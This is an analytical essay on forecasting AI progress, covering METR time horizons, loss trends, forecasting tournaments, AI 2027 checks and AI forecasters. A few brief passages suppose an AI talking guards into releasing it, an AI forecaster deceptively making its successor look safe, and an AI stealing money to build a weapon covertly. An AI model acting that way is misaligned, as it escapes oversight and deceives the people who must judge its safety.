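METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the length of tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take people, had doubled about every 7 months for six years. Extending this trend, METR predicted that within five years AI would complete many software tasks that take people days or weeks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions that the doubling time might have dropped to 4 months in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for the most recent models.

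If horizons double every $d$ months, they grow by a factor of $2^{m/d}$ in $m$ months.

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months | Growth in 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times | 116 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |
| 3.5 months | 11 times | 116 times | about 13,000 times |

After 24 months of growth from Opus 4.5's estimated horizon, the horizon would be about 52 hours (a little more than a week of full-time work) if it doubles every 7 months, or about 308 hours (nearly eight weeks) if it doubles every 4 months. A mistake about the starting point is less harmful than one about the doubling time because the forecasts stay wrong by the same factor. If the true horizon was half the estimate, every later forecast is also too high by a factor of two.

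ErnestScribbler found a 10% uncertainty in the doubling time, which would change the projected growth over 24 months from 11-fold to somewhere between 9-fold and 14-fold. The choice between a doubling time of 7 months and one of 4 months matters far more, and it depends on which years the forecaster thinks the future will resemble.

A trend may also slow down because it is approaching a limit. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially at first, then more slowly as the food runs out, so a graph of their numbers looks like an S. A standard formula for such a curve is

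$$y(t) = \frac{K}{1 + \left(\frac{K}{y_0} - 1\right)e^{-rt}}$$

where $y_0$ is the starting value, $K$ is the ceiling and $r$ is the early growth rate. Suppose horizons start at one hour and can never exceed 1,000 hours. When simple exponential growth would have brought them to 10 hours, the S-curve is at 9.9, and when exponential growth would have reached 100, it is at 91. Only around 1,000 hours, where the S-curve is at 500, do the two differ by a factor of two, which METR describes as the usual size of its error bars in each direction. By then the horizon is already halfway to its ceiling.

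Forecasters can also underestimate progress, because a new method may keep improving AI systems after an older one levels off. From 2023 to 2025, reinforcement learning made OpenAI's models much more capable while their loss stayed almost flat, so someone who watched only the loss could have concluded that progress had stalled.

### The trend breaks of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of its models' pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wanted developers to adopt the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. The record covered 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of the record for METR, found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and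 by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. At these rates, loss fell more in the nine months after February 2026 than in the three years before.

If the constants in a scaling law stay fixed and a company multiplies its computing power by the same factor every year, the part of its models' loss above the minimum set by the law shrinks by the same percentage each year, so the yearly improvements get smaller. A sudden steepening of the trend needs another cause, such as a much larger training run, a better method or a problem with the measurement.

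gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an unexciting explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account much of the steep stretch is catching up, and it makes more sense to average over the whole period. The average since 2022 is roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the old rate rather than seven times. Don't Worry About the Vase also relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, but doubts it.

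The capability indices show no break matching the steep drop in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis, from a research note of 5 December, that models also differ in how well they use a long chain of output, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. Techkoll adds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and that METR's estimate of the speed-up for OpenAI ranges from four to ten times depending on how it fits the trend. Capability rose for years while OpenAI's loss barely changed, and the indices showed no corresponding jump when the loss finally dropped, which makes it hard to predict one from the other.

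METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

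Outsiders can't check much of the evidence on these trends. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The cause is also in dispute. METR guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. The blogger nostalgebraist points out (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models similarly doubled their pace in 2024, when AI agents were still too weak to explain it. Each company sped up once, at a different time, so Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. If so, the speed-up could be a single step, but if AI assistance caused it, more could follow as the assistants improve. METR has seen internal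 data that nostalgebraist has not, but it called its judgment substantially uncertain, and the public figures fit both explanations.

The earlier change of pace shows how wrong a forecast can be when it extends a past trend. Epoch AI calculates that the best models without step-by-step reasoning gained 6 points a year on its index, while the best reasoning models have gained 14 a year since September 2024. Someone who extended the slower trend from GPT-4's score of 126 in March 2023 would have expected about 146 by June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that month, about 16 points higher, a gap that would have taken nearly three more years to close at the old rate.

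Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of the four measures it checked, the WeirdML test, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed reinforcement learning at that kind of task.

### When AI does some of the research

A trend fitted to earlier years reflects a period when people did nearly all AI research. If AI now does a growing share of that research, the forecaster is extending a trend whose cause has changed. The extreme case would be I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, but even a mild version is enough to make a long-range forecast wrong.

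Suppose horizons double in 7 months, and each doubling then takes 10% less time than the last because better AI speeds up the research. The first three doublings take 19 months, compared with 21 at a constant pace. If the problems get harder faster than the AI helps, so that each doubling takes 10% longer, they take 23 months. METR's error bars are too wide to confidently tell these three cases apart after so few doublings. But ten doublings would take 46 months if the pace keeps increasing, 70 if it stays constant and 112 if it keeps slowing. The accelerating case would also fit infinitely many doublings into 70 months, so something must eventually stop it, but we can't tell from the early data what will stop it or when.

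Steady trends have survived large changes in research effort before. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The extra researchers kept the trend going without making it steeper, and AI systems doing research might do the same. There could also be a limit on how many can usefully work at once. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarizes a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell argues that even millions of virtual researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results.

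*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. It is therefore risky to assume that the pace will return to the old trend. But the finding about bottlenecks covers only one year, which is much too short a period to justify extending the new pace to 2035.

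### Uneven abilities

Each of these trends also covers only certain kinds of task. METR based its original horizons on software and research tasks because they are easy to run and score. An employer could infer a good deal from a person's high score on such tests, since someone who can write a complicated program can usually also follow instructions and read a diagram. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that skill at one task is a much poorer guide to similar skills in AI than in people.

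One of Mitchell's examples is a word problem about a man who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The answer is 190. Researchers at Apple added the irrelevant detail that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average, and found that changes like this made several models perform much worse. The added detail might also confuse a child who could do the original sum, but we would not expect it to confuse someone who could solve advanced mathematics problems. Mitchell adds that people who design tests for humans, such as the bar exam, assume that the candidate has not memorized a large part of the internet.

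Memorization can make a model look better at a skill than it is. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. Mitchell takes this as a strong sign that the earlier problems were in its training data.

The models in these tests are now old, and newer ones may avoid such mistakes. The kiwi results are still good evidence that AI abilities are uneven, because around the same time AI systems were achieving gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A forecaster who knew only about those scores would not have guessed that a remark about small kiwis would cause so many mistakes.

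Performance can differ even within programming. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. Passing the tests and writing code that a maintainer will accept are related skills, but AI systems can progress much further in the first than in the second.

The uneven abilities of AI systems make it harder to forecast their danger as well as their usefulness. An AI that is poor at reading diagrams might still be excellent at finding flaws in software, and its trouble with diagrams would not protect a bank it was attacking. But a plan to take over the world would need many different skills, and one serious weakness might spoil it. A high average score or a list of silly mistakes is not enough to show whether an AI's strengths or its weaknesses matter more.

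### From measured quantities to new abilities

Forecasters who extend a trend in loss, index scores or time horizons are predicting the future value of something researchers already measure. They may get the pace wrong or overlook a ceiling, but their prediction is clear, and researchers can check it against next year's models.

A forecast that a future AI system will be able to talk its guards into releasing it needs both a trend in something measured, such as loss or time horizon, and a claim linking that measure to the new ability. Researchers can test the link once a few systems have the ability to some degree, as they could with arithmetic after the larger versions of GPT-3 began to add correctly. Before then, they have no data to fit and need a theory instead. Astronomers can predict the effects of an asteroid larger than any they have seen strike the Earth because they understand what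 happens in an impact. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a lower loss or a longer time horizon would give a system power over people.

If horizons on METR's scale keep doubling every 7 months from Opus 4.5's estimate, they will reach 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work, in 2032. If they double every 3.5 months, they will reach that level in early 2029. But the scale has a further limit, because it measures each task by how long people take to do it, and some tasks have no human completion time. People worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years without proving it, so until November 2026 nobody could have said where on the scale it belonged. Nor could anyone in the eleventh century have placed designing an air conditioner on it, since that would have required physics that nobody knew.

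## How accurate past forecasts of AI have been

People have forecast AI for about seventy years, so we can now compare many of those forecasts with what happened. Nearly all of them concerned systems that were then at or below human level. This was easier than forecasting superintelligence, because the forecasters knew what it meant to drive a car or solve an algebra problem and only had to judge when a machine would do it.

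### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster can be well calibrated, so that events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and still be useless. Suppose it rains on five days out of ten. Anna gives rain a 50% chance every day, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Ben gives rain an 80% chance on five of the days, and it rains on four of them. He gives it a 20% chance on the other five, and it rains on one. He is also perfectly calibrated, and his forecasts are much more helpful.

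The Brier score rewards both qualities:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Anna scores 0.25. Ben is off by 0.2 on eight days and by 0.8 on two, so he scores 0.16. Carla expects rain on the same days as Ben but says 100% and 0% instead of 80% and 20%. She scores 0.20 because she is certain on the two days she is wrong.

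One event can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. If something she gave a 2% chance happens, she may have been unlucky, and only a longer record can show whether she regularly sets her probabilities too low.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose extinction estimates Narayanan and Kapoor criticized, ran from June to October 2022 and produced one of the best records of this kind. Its 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters, the name Philip Tetlock and his collaborators gave to the most accurate 2% of forecasters in an earlier tournament about world politics. The participants answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, first alone and then in teams. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other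 people's forecasts more accurate.

The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters.

Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but by mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Four of those 38 were about what AI could do. Three used standard tests, which covered competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the results AI achieved.

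| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On that question, the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% forecast has a score of 0.84, where lower is better. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' at about 1 in 500. But the same improvement in language models drove all four results, so the forecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

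The participants overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

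The typical participant failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule. The choice of questions helped the rules somewhat, since many concerned rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. Even so, the result gives little support for overriding a trend because it feels too fast.

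### Forecasts that expected too little

Forecasters had also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics a year before the tournament. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered prizes to skilled forecasters for predicting scores on several AI tests. The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. The forecasters' median prediction for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the real score was 50.3%. They had expected AI to pass 50% in 2025, a prediction that Steinhardt found surprisingly bold. They did better on two tests of computer vision. One of these measured how well systems resist deliberately misleading images, and progress on it was slightly slower than they expected.

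In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when developers could build AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used biology to estimate how much computation the training would take, then asked when a developer could afford that much. She didn't claim to know how anyone would build the AI.

Suppose the brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second. Thirty years is about $10^9$ seconds, so a machine that learned as efficiently as a growing person would need roughly $10^{24}$ operations. But evolution also had to produce the brain's design, which Cotra estimated took about $10^{41}$ operations. These two "biological anchors" differ by a factor of $10^{17}$. Cotra gave most of the weight to estimates in between, based on how much training neural networks need, and got a median date of about 2050.

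Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the brain's computation is a poor guide to how much a machine of quite different design would need. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. Scott Alexander later judged that her premises had held up impressively, especially the one that more computing power would keep producing more capable systems, but that the date was about twenty years too late.

Much of the error came from Cotra's assumption that better methods would halve the computing power needed for a given result every two to three years. Epoch AI later estimated that for language models it had been halving about every eight months. Over six years, halving every two and a half years cuts the computing power needed for training by a factor of about 5, and halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of 512. At Cotra's pace, better methods would take about sixteen more years to make up the difference,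 so her date could be far off even if she was right about the cause of progress.

AI researchers' forecasts have also moved toward earlier dates. The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading conferences when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Nearly all of the change came in the year after ChatGPT's release. The dates haven't always moved earlier, though. A smaller survey of other groups in 2012 and 2013 had found a median between 2040 and 2050.

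If forecasters use evidence well, they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they would already have made it. A long run of revisions toward earlier dates suggests that they react too slowly to new evidence, though three surveys aren't enough to prove it.

The dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out in its review of forecasting methods. The 2023 survey asked some researchers when all occupations would become fully automatable, and their median answer was 2116. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. A shift of 13 years is hard to interpret when wording can change the answer this much.

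More recent forecasts have missed by larger margins, especially in mathematics. A December 2024 survey asked over 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd reports that AI solved such a problem in September 2026 and the Riemann hypothesis in November.

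Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would reach 97% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, in 2030. It reached 94% in September 2026. Todd thinks he was wrong partly because he often chose a number halfway between the old pace of progress and the faster pace since 2024. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last.

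Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, did much better when he said at the beginning of 2025 that AI might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem. Forecasters had reason to discount this because his company benefits from excitement about AI. The superforecaster Dan Mayland describes in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* how he weighed the prediction and settled on a 40% chance by 2030. The institute's expert panel, a regular survey of more than 300 specialists and 60 superforecasters, had a median of about 20%.

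However, Mayland gave only 2% for 2027, because the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution. A proof from November 2026 can't qualify before late 2028. His 2% will probably earn a nearly perfect score, even though AI proved the Riemann hypothesis more than a year before the deadline. So a good score can reflect careful reading of the rules more than foresight about AI.

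The same panel had trouble keeping up with METR's time horizons. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability was 1.5 hours, the panelists estimated what that figure would be by the end of the year. Experts said 3.4 hours and superforecasters said 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a new model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

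### Forecasts that expected too much

Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress since the field began. In 1958 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

Self-driving cars are the best-known recent case. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would have them within five years, and in 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. At the end of 2024, driverless cars provided 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States, according to the baseline the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel.

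AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions and had settled five by August 2026. Only one, that AI would win an olympiad gold medal, had come true on time. The misses were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and predictions that in 2025 AI would write 90% of code and AI agents would join the workforce. The site deliberately picks the loudest claims, so one in five isn't a fair estimate of how often AI forecasts succeed. It also counts a late prediction as a miss whether it comes true a few months late or decades late. Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. Things they said would happen in six months generally took six to 18 months.

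Forecasts from 421 people surveyed at the start of 2025 show both kinds of error. Most of them were early in their careers, and half expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
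| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

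These are respectable forecasts for a year in which several of the scores doubled or tripled. They may have been more accurate than the earlier ones partly because the forecasters already expected fast progress, but the forecasters also had to look only a year ahead.

The size and direction of the error in AI forecasts seem to differ from one kind of question to the next, so nobody can correct a forecast just by making it bolder. Some evidence suggests that people underestimate AI in the laboratory and overestimate it in the world. Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, since a driverless car needs factories, permits and a separate launch in each city. AI Impacts' 2016 survey also fits this pattern, because language systems later improved faster than researchers expected and robots more slowly. Revenue is an exception, since it depends on adoption by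 customers, yet even these enthusiastic forecasters guessed only about half of it.

### Checks on AI 2027

Most scenarios about superintelligence are too vague to score. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is an exception because it attaches dates and numbers to the steps it describes. In its scenario, AI takes over programming at leading companies and then advances to superintelligence during 2027.

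In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, estimated that the quantities they measured were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted. At 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months from the scenario's publication to the start of 2027 would become 32, and the 33 months to the end of that year would become 51. The events predicted for 2027 would then run from about December 2027 to the middle of 2029.

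The estimate rose as more data came in. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace at about 75% in July 2026, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90% in August. People grading their own forecast may be generous. The result also depends on how they combine the items. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, the February figure rose from 65% to 75%.

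METR's November report on Anthropic changed the forecasts of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues much more than any of these checks had. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they calculate from the report that AI is already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They all now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

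*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) announced in April that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he moved it again, to November 2027. Others also revised their views. In November, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

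The scenario's record so far is good. Events have followed its detailed story at about three-quarters of the predicted speed, which makes it much more accurate than the survey medians were. But the checks cover the part of the story that most resembled the recent past. The November update also depends on METR's guess about how much AI contributed to Anthropic's acceleration, and other researchers dispute that guess. The earlier model gave a probability below 4% to something its makers later accepted, so it probably left out an important factor, and the revised model may have too.

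### A limit that wasn't one

Forecasters also rely on beliefs about what any system could ever do. One such belief was that no multiplication method could be faster than the one children learn at school, which takes about $n^2$ steps for two $n$-digit numbers. Murtagh (2026), in *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*, recounts that mathematicians held this belief for millennia, until Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found a faster method in 1960.

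To multiply $10a + b$ by $10c + d$ at school, children work out four products: $ac$, $ad$, $bc$ and $bd$. Karatsuba noticed that the two middle products are needed only as a sum, and that

$$ad + bc = (a+b)(c+d) - ac - bd$$

Three multiplications are therefore enough. Splitting longer numbers in half, and then splitting the halves again, reduces the total to about $n^{1.585}$ steps. For numbers with a million digits, that is about three billion steps instead of a trillion.

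In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen came close to $n \log n$ steps and conjectured that nobody could do better. Other mathematicians reached $n \log n$ in 2019, and most experts thought that was the end of the matter. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method that takes fewer. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, gives the number of steps as proportional to

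$$n\,(\log n)^{1 - 1.63 \times 10^{-55}}$$

The improvement refutes the conjecture but has no practical value. For numbers with a trillion digits, it amounts to about six parts in $10^{55}$, far less than a single step.

A larger improvement followed for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and runs inside every mobile phone. The standard method, which dates from 1965, needs about $N \log N$ operations for $N$ samples. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes OpenAI's November proof that, in the standard theoretical model, the minimum is close to $N\sqrt{\log N}$. For a million samples, $\log_2 N$ is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, although overheads in the new method may cancel the gain at that size.

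Nobody had proved that $n \log n$ was the limit for multiplication. People believed it because the formula was elegant and good mathematicians had failed to beat it for half a century. That was reasonable evidence about what mathematicians would find next year, but weaker evidence about what a new kind of searcher would find. By contrast, there is a proof that no one, including a superintelligence, can guarantee finding a customer in a sorted index of a billion with fewer than 30 comparisons. So a claim that a superintelligence couldn't do something is much stronger when it rests on a proof than when it rests on a long history of failed attempts.

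### How well AI systems forecast

AI systems now make forecasts too. Developers usually start with an ordinary language model and add a program that makes it search for news, look up how often similar events have happened, and average several attempts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked one such system how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. It consulted 212 sources in five minutes and gave a probability of 7%. A second system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is some evidence that the method works, but all three could be wrong for the same reason.

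Alexander also met a founder who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Such stories are hard to evaluate because people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it at conferences.

Tests on past events can also mislead, because a model's training data may include the outcomes and the model can't reliably ignore them when asked. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, therefore discounts several papers that found AI equal to superforecasters on questions with known answers.

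Metaculus avoids this by asking about events that haven't happened yet. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems, on a logarithmic scale where zero is a tie. The AI team was behind by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. A gap of 20 means the AI team gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the professionals did. By spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that it fell to 0.26 in the summer, too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

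ForecastBench, a separate test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, shows a similar change. In October 2025 superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best language model 0.101, where lower is better. Those are roughly the scores a forecaster would get by always giving the correct outcome a probability of 72% and 68%, respectively. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably caught up with skilled forecasters. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and has since started working with a company that makes AI forecasters. Good Judgment, which sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary made superforecasters sound more bullish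 about AI than its full report did, and that people and AI should forecast together.

Better AI forecasters would help with some questions about superintelligence. An AI can read every published measurement and update thousands of forecasts a day, and it might suggest outcomes that no person had thought of. But tests of AI forecasting measure only how well AI answers questions that people have already written and whose answers become known within months. Nobody has tested whether AI is good at noticing questions that people have failed to ask. An AI that forecast as well as a superforecaster would also still be less capable than the superintelligence it was forecasting.

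People could ask each generation of AI to forecast the next one. Each forecaster would be closer in ability to the system it was forecasting than people would be, but people would have to trust every forecaster in the chain. An AI that wanted its successor built would have a reason to make the successor look safe, and a record of honest forecasts about elections and inflation would be only weak evidence that its forecast about the successor was honest too.

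### From near-term questions to superintelligence

The tournament's organizers had hoped to learn whose views on extinction to trust by seeing who forecast the near future best, but the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and views on long-term risks were all close to zero. Likewise, in the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later.

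The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. They expected one of the best questions to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Both groups could learn the answer to every near-term question and still disagree, because they disagree about what happens afterwards.

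Extinction forecasts are also hard to evaluate because nobody will be left to score them if humanity goes extinct. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecast of 0.38% will get a Brier score of 0.00001 and a forecast of 3% will get 0.0009, so the lower forecast will look slightly better whatever the true risk was.

The record is much more useful on timing. It gives forecasters good reason to take early dates seriously for abilities that developers can train and test cheaply, such as mathematics and programming, and to allow for longer delays where progress depends on factories, regulators or public trust. Forecasters who had done this in 2022 would have put the chance of an AI winning the olympiad gold medal much higher than 2.3%.

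The tournament's next group of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, that would be another serious forecasting error about when AI reaches human level, but it would not show whether people could control a system far above that level.

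## What the lack of a described mechanism is evidence for

Because nobody can score forecasts of human extinction, many people judge them by whether the forecaster can explain how everyone would die. Nielsen heard an AI investor complain that "the doomers never describe in convincing detail how things will go bad". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, make a similar complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). Critics tell them that their work will destroy the world, and they write that they would like to reply but can't find a standard argument to reply to.

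Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, makes the complaint more precise with a common formula for risk:

$$R = H \times E \times V$$

$H$ is the probability of a hazard, $E$ is the value of whatever is exposed to it, and $V$ is how vulnerable that thing is. For a flood, these might be the chance that the river bursts its banks, the value of the houses beside it, and the share of that value the water would destroy. For extinction, $E$ includes every human life. But people usually name the hazard only as "AI", which Benthall considers far too imprecise. They also don't always agree about the loss. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization.

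Forecasters who do describe a mechanism get the opposite complaint. If one writes that an AI will steal money, hire people who don't know who they work for, and have them secretly build a weapon, readers will call this science fiction because so many things would have to go as planned. According to the Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026), debates over the plausibility of such scenarios have become more heated since several executives endorsed slowing AI development for safety reasons.

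Critics dismiss a forecast of catastrophe as improbable if it gives details and as vague if it leaves them out.

### Why detail makes a story less likely and more convincing

The complaint about detailed stories follows from a basic rule of probability. For any two claims $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \le P(A)$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2060, and a 20% chance that such a catastrophe would involve the AI bribing a government official. The chance of a catastrophe involving such a bribe is then 2%. Each further detail lowers the probability, unless that detail was already certain given the others.

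People often judge an outcome to be more likely when they are also told how it might come about. At a conference in 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second, even though the second scenario is only one of the ways the first could happen.

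The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations, which made it easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman called this kind of mistake the conjunction fallacy. Their best-known example was Linda, an imaginary woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. When they asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the feminist bank teller. Some critics think many of the students took "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist, in which case those students made no mistake. That reading can't explain the forecasters' answers, because neither group saw the other's question.

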